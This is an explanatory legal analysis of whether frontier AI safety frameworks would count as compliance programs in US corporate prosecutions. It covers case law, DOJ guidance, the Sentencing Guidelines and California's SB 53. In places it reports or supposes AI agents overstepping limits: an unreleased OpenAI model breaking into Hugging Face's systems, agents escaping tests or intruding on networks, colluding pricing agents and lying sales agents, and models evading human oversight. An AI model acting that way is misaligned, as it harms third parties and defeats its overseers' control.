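# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks would count as effective compliance programs in a criminal prosecution

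## How companies are prosecuted and what frontier safety frameworks are

In the United States, prosecutors can indict a company, a jury can convict it and a judge can fine it. Because a company can act only through people, courts treat its employees' acts as its own.

Most large companies try to keep their employees within the law with a compliance program, an internal system for preventing and detecting crime. Prosecutors and judges are more lenient with a company if its program was good. The leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. From the outside, these frameworks look a little like compliance programs, so a developer under criminal investigation would have good reason to show its framework to the prosecutor and ask for credit.

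### Why a good program is no defence

Under the rule of respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", a company is guilty of a crime if an employee or agent commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer falsifies a test report for a federal agency, hoping to win the company a contract. Because the engineer acted on the job and for the company's benefit, the company is guilty too, even though its own rules forbid this and nobody senior knew.

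A much-cited example is *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, including California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Hotels, restaurants and their suppliers in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions. The association asked suppliers for one per cent of their sales to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to buy less from any supplier that did not pay. This was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. One of the hotel companies, Western International, had a policy of buying on price, quality and service alone. Its Portland manager and his assistant twice told the hotel's purchasing agent not to take part in the boycott. The agent threatened a supplier anyway, and testified that he did so out of anger at the supplier's representative.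 Western International was still convicted, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

The judges gave practical reasons. In a big, decentralised company it is hard to find the individual who broke antitrust law, and the company keeps the profit. Employees under pressure to make money are unlikely to take a general instruction to obey the law seriously. If the company itself risks conviction, its owners and managers have a reason to make sure employees follow the instruction. A defence lawyer could use one sentence of the opinion, in which the court wrote that the company could not avoid liability by giving its staff orders without enforcing them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". This may mean that a company that did enforce them would avoid liability. The court was also interpreting only one statute. Most offences under it need no specific intent, and the court observed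 that judges impose this kind of liability more readily under such statutes.

The Second Circuit's *USA v. Ionia Management* (2009) leaves little room for that hope, at least in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the states that court covers. Ionia managed an oil tanker whose crew pumped oily waste into the sea through a hose that bypassed the ship's cleaning equipment. The crew then falsified the ship's oil record book, hid the hose from inspectors and lied to the Coast Guard. A jury convicted Ionia on all 18 counts, and the judge fined it $4.9 million. On appeal, the US Chamber of Commerce and several other groups asked the court to change the rule so that prosecutors would have to prove, as a separate element, that the company lacked effective policies to deter and detect crime. They pointed to Supreme Court rulings that let employers defend against some harassment claims by showing they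 had reasonable policies. They also cited the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures, which gives a company a defence if its officers used due diligence to prevent the crime.

The court refused, holding that a program, "however extensive", does not immunise a company whose employees break the law within the scope of their authority. It was quoting its own 1989 decision in a case against Twentieth Century Fox. Ionia is a poor test of a good program, since the ship's chief engineers had themselves ordered the crew to use the hose. The court also noted that it did not have to consider the argument, because Ionia had not made it, but it still answered plainly. It left a program one small role at trial, as evidence on whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job. Perkins Coie's *Second Circuit Says No Cutback on Corporate Criminal Liability*, a law firm's note on the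 decision, concludes that companies need their programs instead to avoid or soften the consequences of liability.

Even an excellent frontier safety framework would probably not get a developer acquitted in federal court. It could help only if an official with discretion over the case chose to take it into account.

### Where a program does count

That discretion applies at three points, the first of which is the decision to charge. The Justice Manual, the Justice Department's rulebook for its prosecutors, lists the adequacy and effectiveness of the company's compliance program among the factors they should weigh. A prosecutor who could charge a company may decide not to, which lawyers call a declination.

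If the prosecutor pursues the case, the program can still affect the terms of a settlement. In a non-prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files no charge as long as the company meets set conditions. In a deferred prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files a charge, suspends it, and drops it later if the company has met its conditions. The quality of the program helps determine which of these agreements a company gets, if either, how much it pays, and whether it must accept an outside monitor.

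Sentencing is the last point at which a compliance program can matter. Federal judges sentence companies under Chapter Eight of the US Sentencing Guidelines (the organizational guidelines), and an effective program can lower the fine and affect the terms of probation. The guidelines for fines do not cover every crime. They did not cover the offence in Ionia's case, so the judge set the fine under general sentencing statutes.

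The relevant date also differs. Courts setting the fine consider the program the company had at the time of the misconduct. Prosecutors consider both that program and the one in place when they decide whether to charge, so a company that repairs its program after the crime can still get some credit from them.

### The two sets of criteria

Prosecutors in the Justice Department's Criminal Division work from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), or ECCP, last known to have changed in September 2024. It has three basic questions:

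1. Is the program well designed?
2. Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to function?
3. Does it work in practice?

Under each question, the guide lists topics for prosecutors to raise with the company. The topics on design include risk assessment, written policies, training, confidential reporting and the handling of outside contractors. Prosecutors start with risk assessment. They consider the company's business and how it determined which kinds of misconduct were most likely, then whether the program fits those risks. The topics are neither a checklist nor a formula, and a prosecutor may give credit to a program that focused on the right risks even if it failed to prevent the crime in question.

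The ECCP already mentions AI. Prosecutors may ask how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, and what it does about deliberate or reckless misuse of AI, including by insiders. These questions seem meant for companies that use AI rather than build it, though developers do both.

Judges have a more formal test. Under §8B2.1 of the guidelines, set out in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013), a company must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime and must promote a culture of obeying the law. At a minimum, that takes seven things:

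1. Standards and procedures to prevent and detect criminal conduct.
2. A board that understands and oversees the program, a senior person responsible for it, and day-to-day managers with adequate resources, authority and access to the board.
3. Reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal or similar conduct out of positions of substantial authority.
4. Training and regular communication for directors, employees and, where appropriate, agents.
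5. Monitoring and auditing, periodic evaluation of the program, and a channel for reporting or asking about possible crimes without fear of retaliation.
6. Incentives to follow the program, and discipline for those who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps against them.
7. A reasonable response once a crime comes to light, including changes to the program.

The company must also reassess its risk of criminal conduct from time to time and adjust all seven accordingly. As in the ECCP, a program that missed the crime now before the court may still have been generally effective.

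Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's commentary, large organisations must generally do all this with more formality and more resources than small ones. A company's failure to follow "applicable industry practice", or the standards in any applicable regulation, also weighs against it. A developer without a safety framework might therefore have to explain why it has none, if a judge came to see such frameworks as part of how a careful AI company prevents crime.

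### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its framework on 19 September that year, and OpenAI followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

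A typical framework starts from a short list of threats. The most common are that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, help someone carry out large cyberattacks, or automate AI research and so speed up the arrival of even more capable models. For each threat, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. It then tests its models against the thresholds and says what it will do if a model reaches one. METR's tally shows that the twelve frameworks vary a good deal in how much of this they contain.

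| Part of the framework | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test models | 9 |
| Full elicitation | How it will avoid underestimating a model in tests | 7 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures to stop people misusing a released model | 12 |
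| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the model itself | 11 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

Frontier safety frameworks mainly address harms on an enormous scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's framework addresses existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. A few frameworks include harms closer to those in ordinary legal cases. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's also includes large-scale unlawful discrimination.

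For governance, the frameworks usually name a group of people and set up a reporting line to the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### One rule at work

The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules, and OpenAI had reason to use one of its strictest in the summer of 2026. Its framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.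 The rule requires only that these measures be specified, which is a weaker condition than requiring them to be built and tested.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI took these steps partly because of Astra and partly to secure its research environment after another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

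On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first OpenAI model classed at that level. In expert-led tests, the model had combined previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser until it could run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI judged in the same post that the new safeguards were sufficient for release, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

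Much of this record would help a defence lawyer. OpenAI had written the rule well over a year before the model triggered it, and the company stopped work that, by its own account, was expensive to stop. A prosecutor would probably emphasise that OpenAI made the decisions itself. It set the threshold, ran or arranged the tests, chose which work to pause, continued smaller training runs under stricter controls, and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

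### Frameworks that keep changing

The rule may not survive in that form. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Anthropic has revised its own more often, going through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Prosecutors and judges both expect a company to learn from experience, so frequent revision does not count against a compliance program, but they would want to know the reason for each change. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy, and extended the limit to six months. In the version history it keeps online, Anthropic (2026) says the longer interval avoids rushed, lower-quality tests. That is plausible, but a company that simply found the old limit inconvenient would give the same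 explanation.

A larger change came in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to commit to alone. Anthropic argues that the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on. That may be right, but for a prosecutor, a recommendation to the industry is not a procedure that Anthropic's own employees have to follow.

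Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and uses separate documents to address requirements such as those of California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI similarly kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and published a companion document in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European rules. An investigator who wanted either company's framework would therefore need to ask for more than one document.

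No court or prosecutor is known to have decided whether any of these frameworks is a compliance program, let alone an effective one. Answering that question therefore requires comparing the frameworks with each of the criteria. At first look, compliance programs and the frameworks overlap somewhat, since both involve assessing risks, assigning responsibility, reporting to a board and revising the rules. But the sentencing guidelines define a compliance program as one designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct, while Anthropic and OpenAI designed their frameworks to prevent catastrophes.

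## Whether managing catastrophic risk counts as preventing crime

The phrase "a program designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct" comes from the commentary to §8B2.1 and remains in the November 2025 edition of Chapter Eight, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025). The Commission amended its manual again, effective 1 November 2026. The changes that Resch (2026) lists in *U.S. Sentencing Commission* cover drug offences, inflation, multiple counts and a few other subjects, but not compliance programs.

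The Commission wants companies to prevent and detect "criminal conduct for which the organization would be vicariously liable", meaning crimes by agents that are attributed to the company under respondeat superior. Chapter Eight defines an agent as any individual with authority to act for the company, including directors, officers, employees and independent contractors. Neither a customer who misuses a chatbot nor a spy who steals the model has that authority. The model itself may have considerable freedom to act for the company, but it is not an individual in the ordinary legal sense.

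Frontier safety frameworks mostly deal with those customers, spies and models. Suppose a stranger asks a chatbot for help making a nerve agent, and a filter that the developer installed under its framework blocks the answer. The developer has helped to prevent a terrible crime. But if the filter had failed, the developer would not automatically have been guilty of the stranger's crime, so the filter does little of what the Commission describes. If a sales manager knowingly switched the filter off to keep a lucrative customer, however, the developer could well be guilty of whatever crime the manager had helped to commit, and a judge would want to know what it had done to control its sales managers.

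The U.S. Department of Justice judges a compliance program mainly by how well its design prevents and detects wrongdoing by employees, and by whether managers enforce it or quietly encourage misconduct.

### The risk assessment a judge would expect

Section 8B2.1(c) requires a company to assess the risk of crime. Under note 7 of the commentary, the company considers the nature and seriousness of the possible crimes, how likely each one is in its line of business, and its own history. It then focuses on the most serious and most likely crimes and changes its compliance program to make them less likely.

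The Commission says, for example, that a company whose salespeople can set prices needs procedures against price-fixing, and one whose salespeople are free to describe a product's important features needs procedures against fraud. Many people at an AI developer are similarly free to describe its models when they write reports on new models, brief investors, answer customers' questions about security and bid for government contracts. By the Commission's reasoning, the developer would need procedures to stop them from lying about what a model can do or how the company tested it. Elsewhere in Chapter Eight, the Commission mentions defence contractors who save money by not testing a product as required. A developer that skipped promised safety tests before selling a model to the Pentagon would be doing much the same.

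A company's history can add to the risks its assessment should cover. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could hardly leave out computer intrusion, whether or not anybody had committed a crime. Its competitors probably could not either, since the ECCP includes a question about whether a company learns from other companies' troubles as well as its own. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will see intrusions by AI agents as a foreseeable risk and will expect companies that use advanced agents to have reasonable protections.

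A developer could get a rough idea of which crimes are likely from those for which judges have sentenced other organisations. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022) reports that, between 1992 and 2021, fraud accounted for 30.1% of organisational offenders, environmental crime for 24.0%, antitrust offences for 8.4%, food and drug offences for 6.6%, money laundering for 6.1%, and import and export crimes for 5.2%. These figures are a weak guide to frontier AI because about 70% of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees and the data leave out companies that settled without a conviction. Still, they suggest that a developer should worry first about fraud.

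### The risk assessment in the frameworks

The leading frameworks start from a different list. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, the automation of AI research, and models that might work against human control. Anthropic's policy, rewritten in February 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research and development.

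For OpenAI to make a risk a tracked category, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It must also be new, meaning that people could not cause the same harm without frontier AI. These criteria are sensible for catastrophes, but they exclude nearly everything a fraud prosecutor would look for. When a finance director misleads investors, the crime is an old one, the amount is usually far less than hundreds of billions of dollars, and a court can order the company to pay the money back.

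Of the factors in note 7, the frameworks do best on seriousness. Few ordinary compliance departments have thought as hard about the worst harm their company could contribute to. The frameworks do much worse on likelihood, because a developer that selects risks for their severity has no reason to include common crimes of moderate severity. They also treat history differently from note 7. Developers revise their frameworks after incidents with models, but a past export violation or a misleading statement to a customer would not normally lead to a new capability threshold.

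The gap is as wide under the ECCP, which also emphasises the most likely misconduct. Its examples of risk sources include where a company operates, its dealings with foreign governments, its use of outside contractors, and its spending on gifts, travel and political donations. These all matter to a company that is building data centres abroad and lobbying legislators at home, but they have little to do with whether its latest model can design a virus.

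The frameworks offer a good method because they tie repeated tests to specific action. Under the ECCP, prosecutors ask whether a company bases its periodic review on a snapshot in time or on continuing access to operational data, and a developer with a serious testing program could give a better answer than many banks. But the developer would have to apply this method to its own employees' crimes before a prosecutor could accept the result as the risk assessment the law requires.

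### The Justice Department's questions about AI

The Criminal Division added most of its questions about AI to the ECCP in September 2024. Earlier that year, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco had announced that prosecutors would consider how companies reduce the risk of misusing AI, according to a department official's speech published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. A framework helps a company answer some of the questions much more than others.

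One question is how the company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law. A safety framework is a poor answer. Under OpenAI's, for instance, testers measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems. They do not have to determine whether an employee who used the model this way would violate a statute, or whether the company had permission to access the system.

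The frameworks are strongest on deliberate or reckless misuse by outsiders, and all twelve in METR's tally include safeguards against it. But the ECCP specifically mentions insiders, and the frameworks mainly address the risk that insiders will steal the model. Even there, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards in May 2025 so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. An employee could also commit a crime without stealing anything, for example by using a version with few safeguards to read a competitor's email for the company's benefit. The company could then be guilty too under respondeat superior.

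Prosecutors may also ask whether controls keep the technology to its intended purposes. Safeguards under a framework do this only in part, by blocking certain dangerous uses, such as help with weapons. For other misuse, such as spam and stalking, developers rely mainly on separate usage policies and the staff who enforce them.

Prosecutors may ask what baseline of human decision-making a company uses to assess its AI. The department does not elaborate, but it seems interested mainly in cases where AI takes over a decision that a person used to make, such as approving a payment or screening a customer. The useful comparison in those cases is how often the person got it wrong, and whether the person would have noticed something illegal. The human comparisons in frameworks are about ability instead. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, refers to the help that a capable mid-career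 research engineer would give.

Another question is whether the company has built AI risk into its enterprise risk management, the process a large company uses to track its financial, legal and operational risks together. A framework with a reporting line to the board partly does this. But if the legal and finance departments don't also receive the framework's results, the company may know that its model has become dangerous without noticing that a statement to investors has become false.

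The ECCP also includes questions about accountability, employee training, and whether controls keep the company's AI reliable and within the law and the company's code of conduct. Tests for deception or sabotage by a model would help with reliability. The reference to a code of conduct presupposes that the company has a separate document of rules for its people, which its AI controls can refer to.

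On 3 December 2026 the Attorney General, Todd Blanche, added to this guidance. According to a Department of Justice press release (2026), the addition covers companies that develop, deploy or use "SI" (Super Intelligence), now the federal government's official term for AI, so there is little doubt that prosecutors may apply it to frontier developers. The department issued it with its new Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

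The memo creates no new legal duties and requires no particular kind of test. As Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, the memo supplements the ECCP, and prosecutors are to examine what a company permitted its AI to do, who was responsible for oversight, and whether the controls were reasonable given the risks of the work. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, adds that companies should be ready to explain how they track risks and how managers learn of incidents. Setting technical permissions and telling a system to "follow the law" will not be enough by themselves.

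A developer's lawyers should be pleased with much of this. In the press release, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, encouraged companies to limit agents' authority, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing. Developers already take some of these steps under their frameworks. But the memo covers any work that companies give to AI, including routine work such as repricing contracts or answering customers. Most of that work falls far below the level at which a framework would call for special safeguards.

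### Which offences a framework addresses

Most crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge. To convict a company, prosecutors ordinarily have to show that one of its people had that state of mind. Blanche's memo does not change this rule. Robinson quotes its first principle, that "using SI does not change the elements of an offense", and reports that unexpected behaviour by a system does not create criminal liability on its own. People at the company must have taken part with the required state of mind. For some offences, willful blindness, or deliberately avoiding learning the truth, is enough.

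The table lists six offences that a frontier developer could plausibly commit. Its last column concerns the federal rules for calculating a company's fine. Under these rules, an effective program can lower the culpability score, the points total that determines the multiplier on the base fine.

| Offence | How a developer might commit it | Does a framework address it? | Could a program lower the score? |
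|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | Staff knowingly let an AI agent break into another company's network | Largely, through limits on cyber capability and security controls | Usually |
| Fraud on investors or regulators | An executive reports that a model passed tests it failed | Barely; it produces test results but does not control what people say about them | Yes |
| Export violations | Staff send restricted chips or technology abroad without a licence | Barely; its security rules are aimed at theft | No |
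| Obstruction | A manager deletes test logs to hinder an investigation | No | No |
| Aiding a user's crime | Staff knowingly help a customer to run a scam | Only for listed threats, such as biological weapons | Yes, if the rules cover the user's crime |
| Reckless homicide | Managers ignore warnings that a model is encouraging users to kill | Only for deaths on a very large scale | Not applicable; this is state law |

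Computer intrusion is the crime that most closely matches a risk covered by safety frameworks. A developer that contains a model with strong hacking skills, or stops work on it, makes an intrusion less likely. But a prosecution for intrusion is also the most likely to fail for lack of a guilty person. The main federal hacking statute generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If a model unexpectedly escapes from a test, prosecutors may find no one who intended the intrusion. They would have a much stronger case if engineers had directed the model at someone else's system, or had watched it break in and let it continue. A rule about who may approve tests against computers the company does not own would do most to prevent such conduct, but a framework need not contain one.

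A fraud can even be about the framework itself, because investors and officials may rely on its test results, thresholds and promises about safeguards. An executive who lies about a test result commits ordinary fraud, though the facts are unusually technical, and limiting the model's capabilities would not prevent it.

Export law is a concern for the whole industry. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people for allegedly conspiring to send US-assembled AI servers to China. The case concerns hardware, which frontier developers buy and rent in enormous amounts. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export. A framework's security rules might stop a foreign spy from stealing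 a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would not stop a well-meaning engineer from sending a controlled file to a partner abroad.

Obstruction has almost nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. Developers record test results under their frameworks, which helps, but someone, normally a lawyer, still has to order staff to keep those records once an investigation begins.

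Aiding a user's crime generally requires someone at the company to know about the crime and intend to help it succeed. General knowledge that some customers are criminals is not enough, just as a telephone company is not guilty of every fraud its callers commit. The risk of liability arises when employees learn about a particular customer's crime. A safety framework may help if that customer wants a biological weapon, but the staff who enforce the usage policy will matter more if the customer is running fake investment schemes.

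Reckless homicide would be the most interesting test because it requires no intent to kill. Recklessness broadly means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, though states define the offence differently. A company's records could show that managers tested carefully and took a risk seriously, or help convict them by showing that they ignored warnings. The difficulty is that OpenAI's framework is concerned with thousands of deaths, while a jury can convict over one. Florida's 2026 criminal investigation of OpenAI concerns harm far below the framework's scale.

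A developer could also do poorly on this whole list without having committed any crime. Robinson notes that prosecutors can find a company's controls deficient without proving a guilty state of mind under most statutes. The Bank Secrecy Act, which requires financial firms to guard against money laundering, is one of the few exceptions.

### The case for counting a framework

A developer could reasonably reply that some of a framework's rules could be good components of a compliance program, even if the framework as a whole is not "designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct". The Commission requires a program to include "standards and procedures", which it defines to cover both rules of conduct and internal controls, as long as they are "reasonably capable of reducing the likelihood of criminal conduct". A control can meet this definition whatever its author intended. For example, a rule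 that keeps a model with dangerous hacking skills off the open internet makes it less likely that staff will use the model to break into somebody's network.

Other industries rely on controls of this kind, such as the cleaning equipment that the crew bypassed in the *Ionia* case. The equipment is meant to prevent pollution, but illegal dumping is a crime, so a shipping company that makes its crew use it is also preventing crime. It would be odd to refuse the company credit because the equipment was designed to protect the sea. The argument is weaker for AI because no general federal crime covers building or releasing a dangerous model. SB 53 brings managing catastrophic risk closer to preventing crime by making it a legal duty to follow the framework.

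The Attorney General's memo also helps the defence. If prosecutors are going to examine how a developer limits and monitors its agents, they will need to read the documents that describe those limits, and a framework would be an obvious place to start. The memo does not require prosecutors to treat the framework as a complete program, and a sensible defence lawyer would not ask them to.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has proposed a change in the law that would make the argument much stronger. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis starts from the problem that companies could reduce their liability by automating work, even if the harm continued. If a human employee fixes prices or discriminates against loan applicants, the employer may be liable. If software does the same thing, there may be no guilty employee.

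Diamantis would close the gap by treating some algorithms as employees for liability purposes. A company would "employ" an algorithm if it had substantial control over the algorithm and drew substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm caused whenever it would be liable if a human employee had caused it. An earlier article, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), deals with the guilty state of mind. Some philosophers argue that a notebook or calculator can become part of a person's thinking. Diamantis applies this idea to companies, so that the law could sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

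Suppose a developer gives an AI agent a research task, and the agent breaks into another company's network to finish it. The developer trained the agent, can shut it down, and benefits from the research, so it would probably count as the agent's employer. The break-in was a way of doing the assigned job. Forbidding break-ins would not necessarily protect the developer, as the Hilton and Ionia cases show for human employees. If a court also accepted that the agent's processing could supply the intent, the developer could be guilty of computer intrusion even though no human involved wanted the break-in.

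In that world, a framework would look much more like a compliance program. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour before giving it access to important systems would resemble the effort §8B2.1 requires to keep people with a record of misconduct out of positions of substantial authority. Watching an agent's actions would resemble monitoring staff for crime, and changing its training after an incident would resemble the response judges expect after a crime is discovered.

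### Why the argument has limits

No US court is known to have adopted Diamantis's proposal, and the current rules are hard to reconcile with it. Chapter Eight defines an agent as an individual, and the Justice Department, in its newest guidance, still looks for responsible people with the required state of mind. A judge who agreed with Diamantis about what the law should be could still have to apply Chapter Eight's definition.

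The proposal would also require more of a program than the frameworks now provide. Two pricing agents that learned not to compete with each other, or a sales agent that lied to elderly customers, could do serious harm without coming near a threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons. If these systems counted as employees, the company would need rules for their everyday conduct. Some of those rules may exist in other documents about how models should behave, but a framework that covers only catastrophes would leave most of these digital employees unsupervised.

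Another problem would be that developers don't always control their models. A developer that runs an agent for its own research plainly controls it. When a bank licenses a model and uses it to approve loans, the bank chooses the task and receives most of the benefit, so the bank may be the employer. The developer might also be an employer if it kept monitoring the model and could switch it off. Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it has little control over later copies. A framework could therefore cover some models that are not the developer's "employees".

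A defence lawyer would also hesitate to make this argument because it involves a large concession. To claim credit for supervising an AI agent as though it were an employee, the developer would have to accept, or come close to accepting, that the agent's crimes are the developer's own. In many cases the lawyer would do better to argue that no human intended the crime, and offer the framework as evidence that the people in charge were careful.

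The simpler argument about components still holds despite these objections, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A prosecutor might reasonably give weight to a framework's rules on containment when investigating an intrusion, but could disregard the framework as irrelevant when investigating a false statement to investors. A framework's value would depend heavily on the offence, whereas the guidelines call for a program that is generally effective against the company's crimes.

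### What ordinary compliance would have to add

The first missing piece is a code of conduct. The U.S. Department of Justice says prosecutors should first check whether a company has a code that commits it to full compliance with federal law, and whether the code is accessible and applies to all employees. A large developer probably has one, but it would need to show that the people who build, test and sell models follow it, and that the code and the framework work together.

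The compliance staff would then need their own risk assessment, starting with crimes instead of capabilities. For each offence, they would identify which employees could commit it, how likely that was, and what had gone wrong before at their own company or a competitor. The list would include bribery and price-fixing, which are not in the table above, because a company negotiating for land, electricity and government contracts in several countries has well-known opportunities for both.

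Some of the resulting controls would be routine. Before the company published claims about safety, someone independent of the sales team would check them against the test results. Export specialists would decide which chips, files and technical discussions need a licence. When an investigation began, lawyers would issue written orders to preserve logs, and engineers would make sure automatic deletion stopped. Staff who learned that a customer was planning a crime would know whom to tell, even if the crime was too small for the framework to cover.

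Other controls would have to connect the legal and technical teams. Under a framework, when testers find that a model has crossed a cybersecurity threshold, the result goes to the people who decide on safeguards. It should also go to someone who can check whether earlier statements about the model are still true, whether the company has to notify a regulator, and whether anyone has been using the model on systems without permission. Testers need to know when to call a lawyer, because someone who can recognise a dangerous exploit may not know what an export licence is for. The ECCP includes a question on whether employees with power to approve things know what misconduct to look for.

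The developer would also need rules for AI agents that are far less dangerous than those that trigger its framework. Even an agent with modest abilities can involve the company in a crime if it has access to email, company money or customers' data. For each agent, the company could record what work it may do, which actions need human approval, and who is responsible for the result. Blanche told prosecutors to focus on these matters, and they apply as much to a cheap model that books orders overnight as to the company's most powerful one.

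## Laws that make safety frameworks binding

A developer could adopt all of these controls and still hurt its case by breaking the promises in its framework. Under note 2(B) of the commentary to §8B2.1, failing to follow industry practice or the standards "called for by any applicable governmental regulation" counts against a compliance program. While the frameworks were voluntary, ignoring one was not illegal. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow their frameworks, so a prosecutor can now present a broken promise as a failure to meet a legal standard.

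The U.S. Sentencing Commission's wording fits the prosecutor's case fairly well. California's legislature ordered each developer to write its own safety rules instead of writing detailed ones itself, and a prosecutor could easily describe rules that the state ordered as standards that the law "calls for".

The note helps the defence less, because the Commission does not promise credit to a company that follows the standards. Under note 2(A), judges must consider the same standards when deciding what a company needed to do, so a developer with a clean record could argue that it did what the law expected. The developer would still have to satisfy all seven requirements.

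A judge would also have to decide which standards are "applicable". A defence lawyer would argue that because §8B2.1 is about preventing and detecting crime, the relevant standards should have the same purpose, like the rules that make banks look for money laundering. A prosecutor would reply that the Commission wrote "any", and that SB 53 plainly applies to the company. No court is known to have settled this for AI. A sensible compromise would be to ask whether the broken rule was related to the offence. If staff skipped a containment rule and then used the model to break into a network, the breach should count heavily. A late test for biological risks would be much less relevant to an export violation, though it might still suggest that managers did not take their own rules seriously.

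### What California requires

Most of SB 53's duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A model below the computing threshold is not a "frontier model" under the act, however capable it is.

The central duty in AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, incident response, internal governance, and the protection of model weights against insiders and outsiders. It must also explain how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model will get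 around human oversight. The legislature set no minimum for any of these. For example, a developer must explain how it defines its thresholds, but it chooses them itself.

The framework must deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

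- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user;
- a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The last item is the closest SB 53 comes to criminal law. A developer that takes it seriously has to consider how its model might commit something very like a crime. But the item covers only conduct without meaningful human supervision, so it leaves out crimes that an employee directs.

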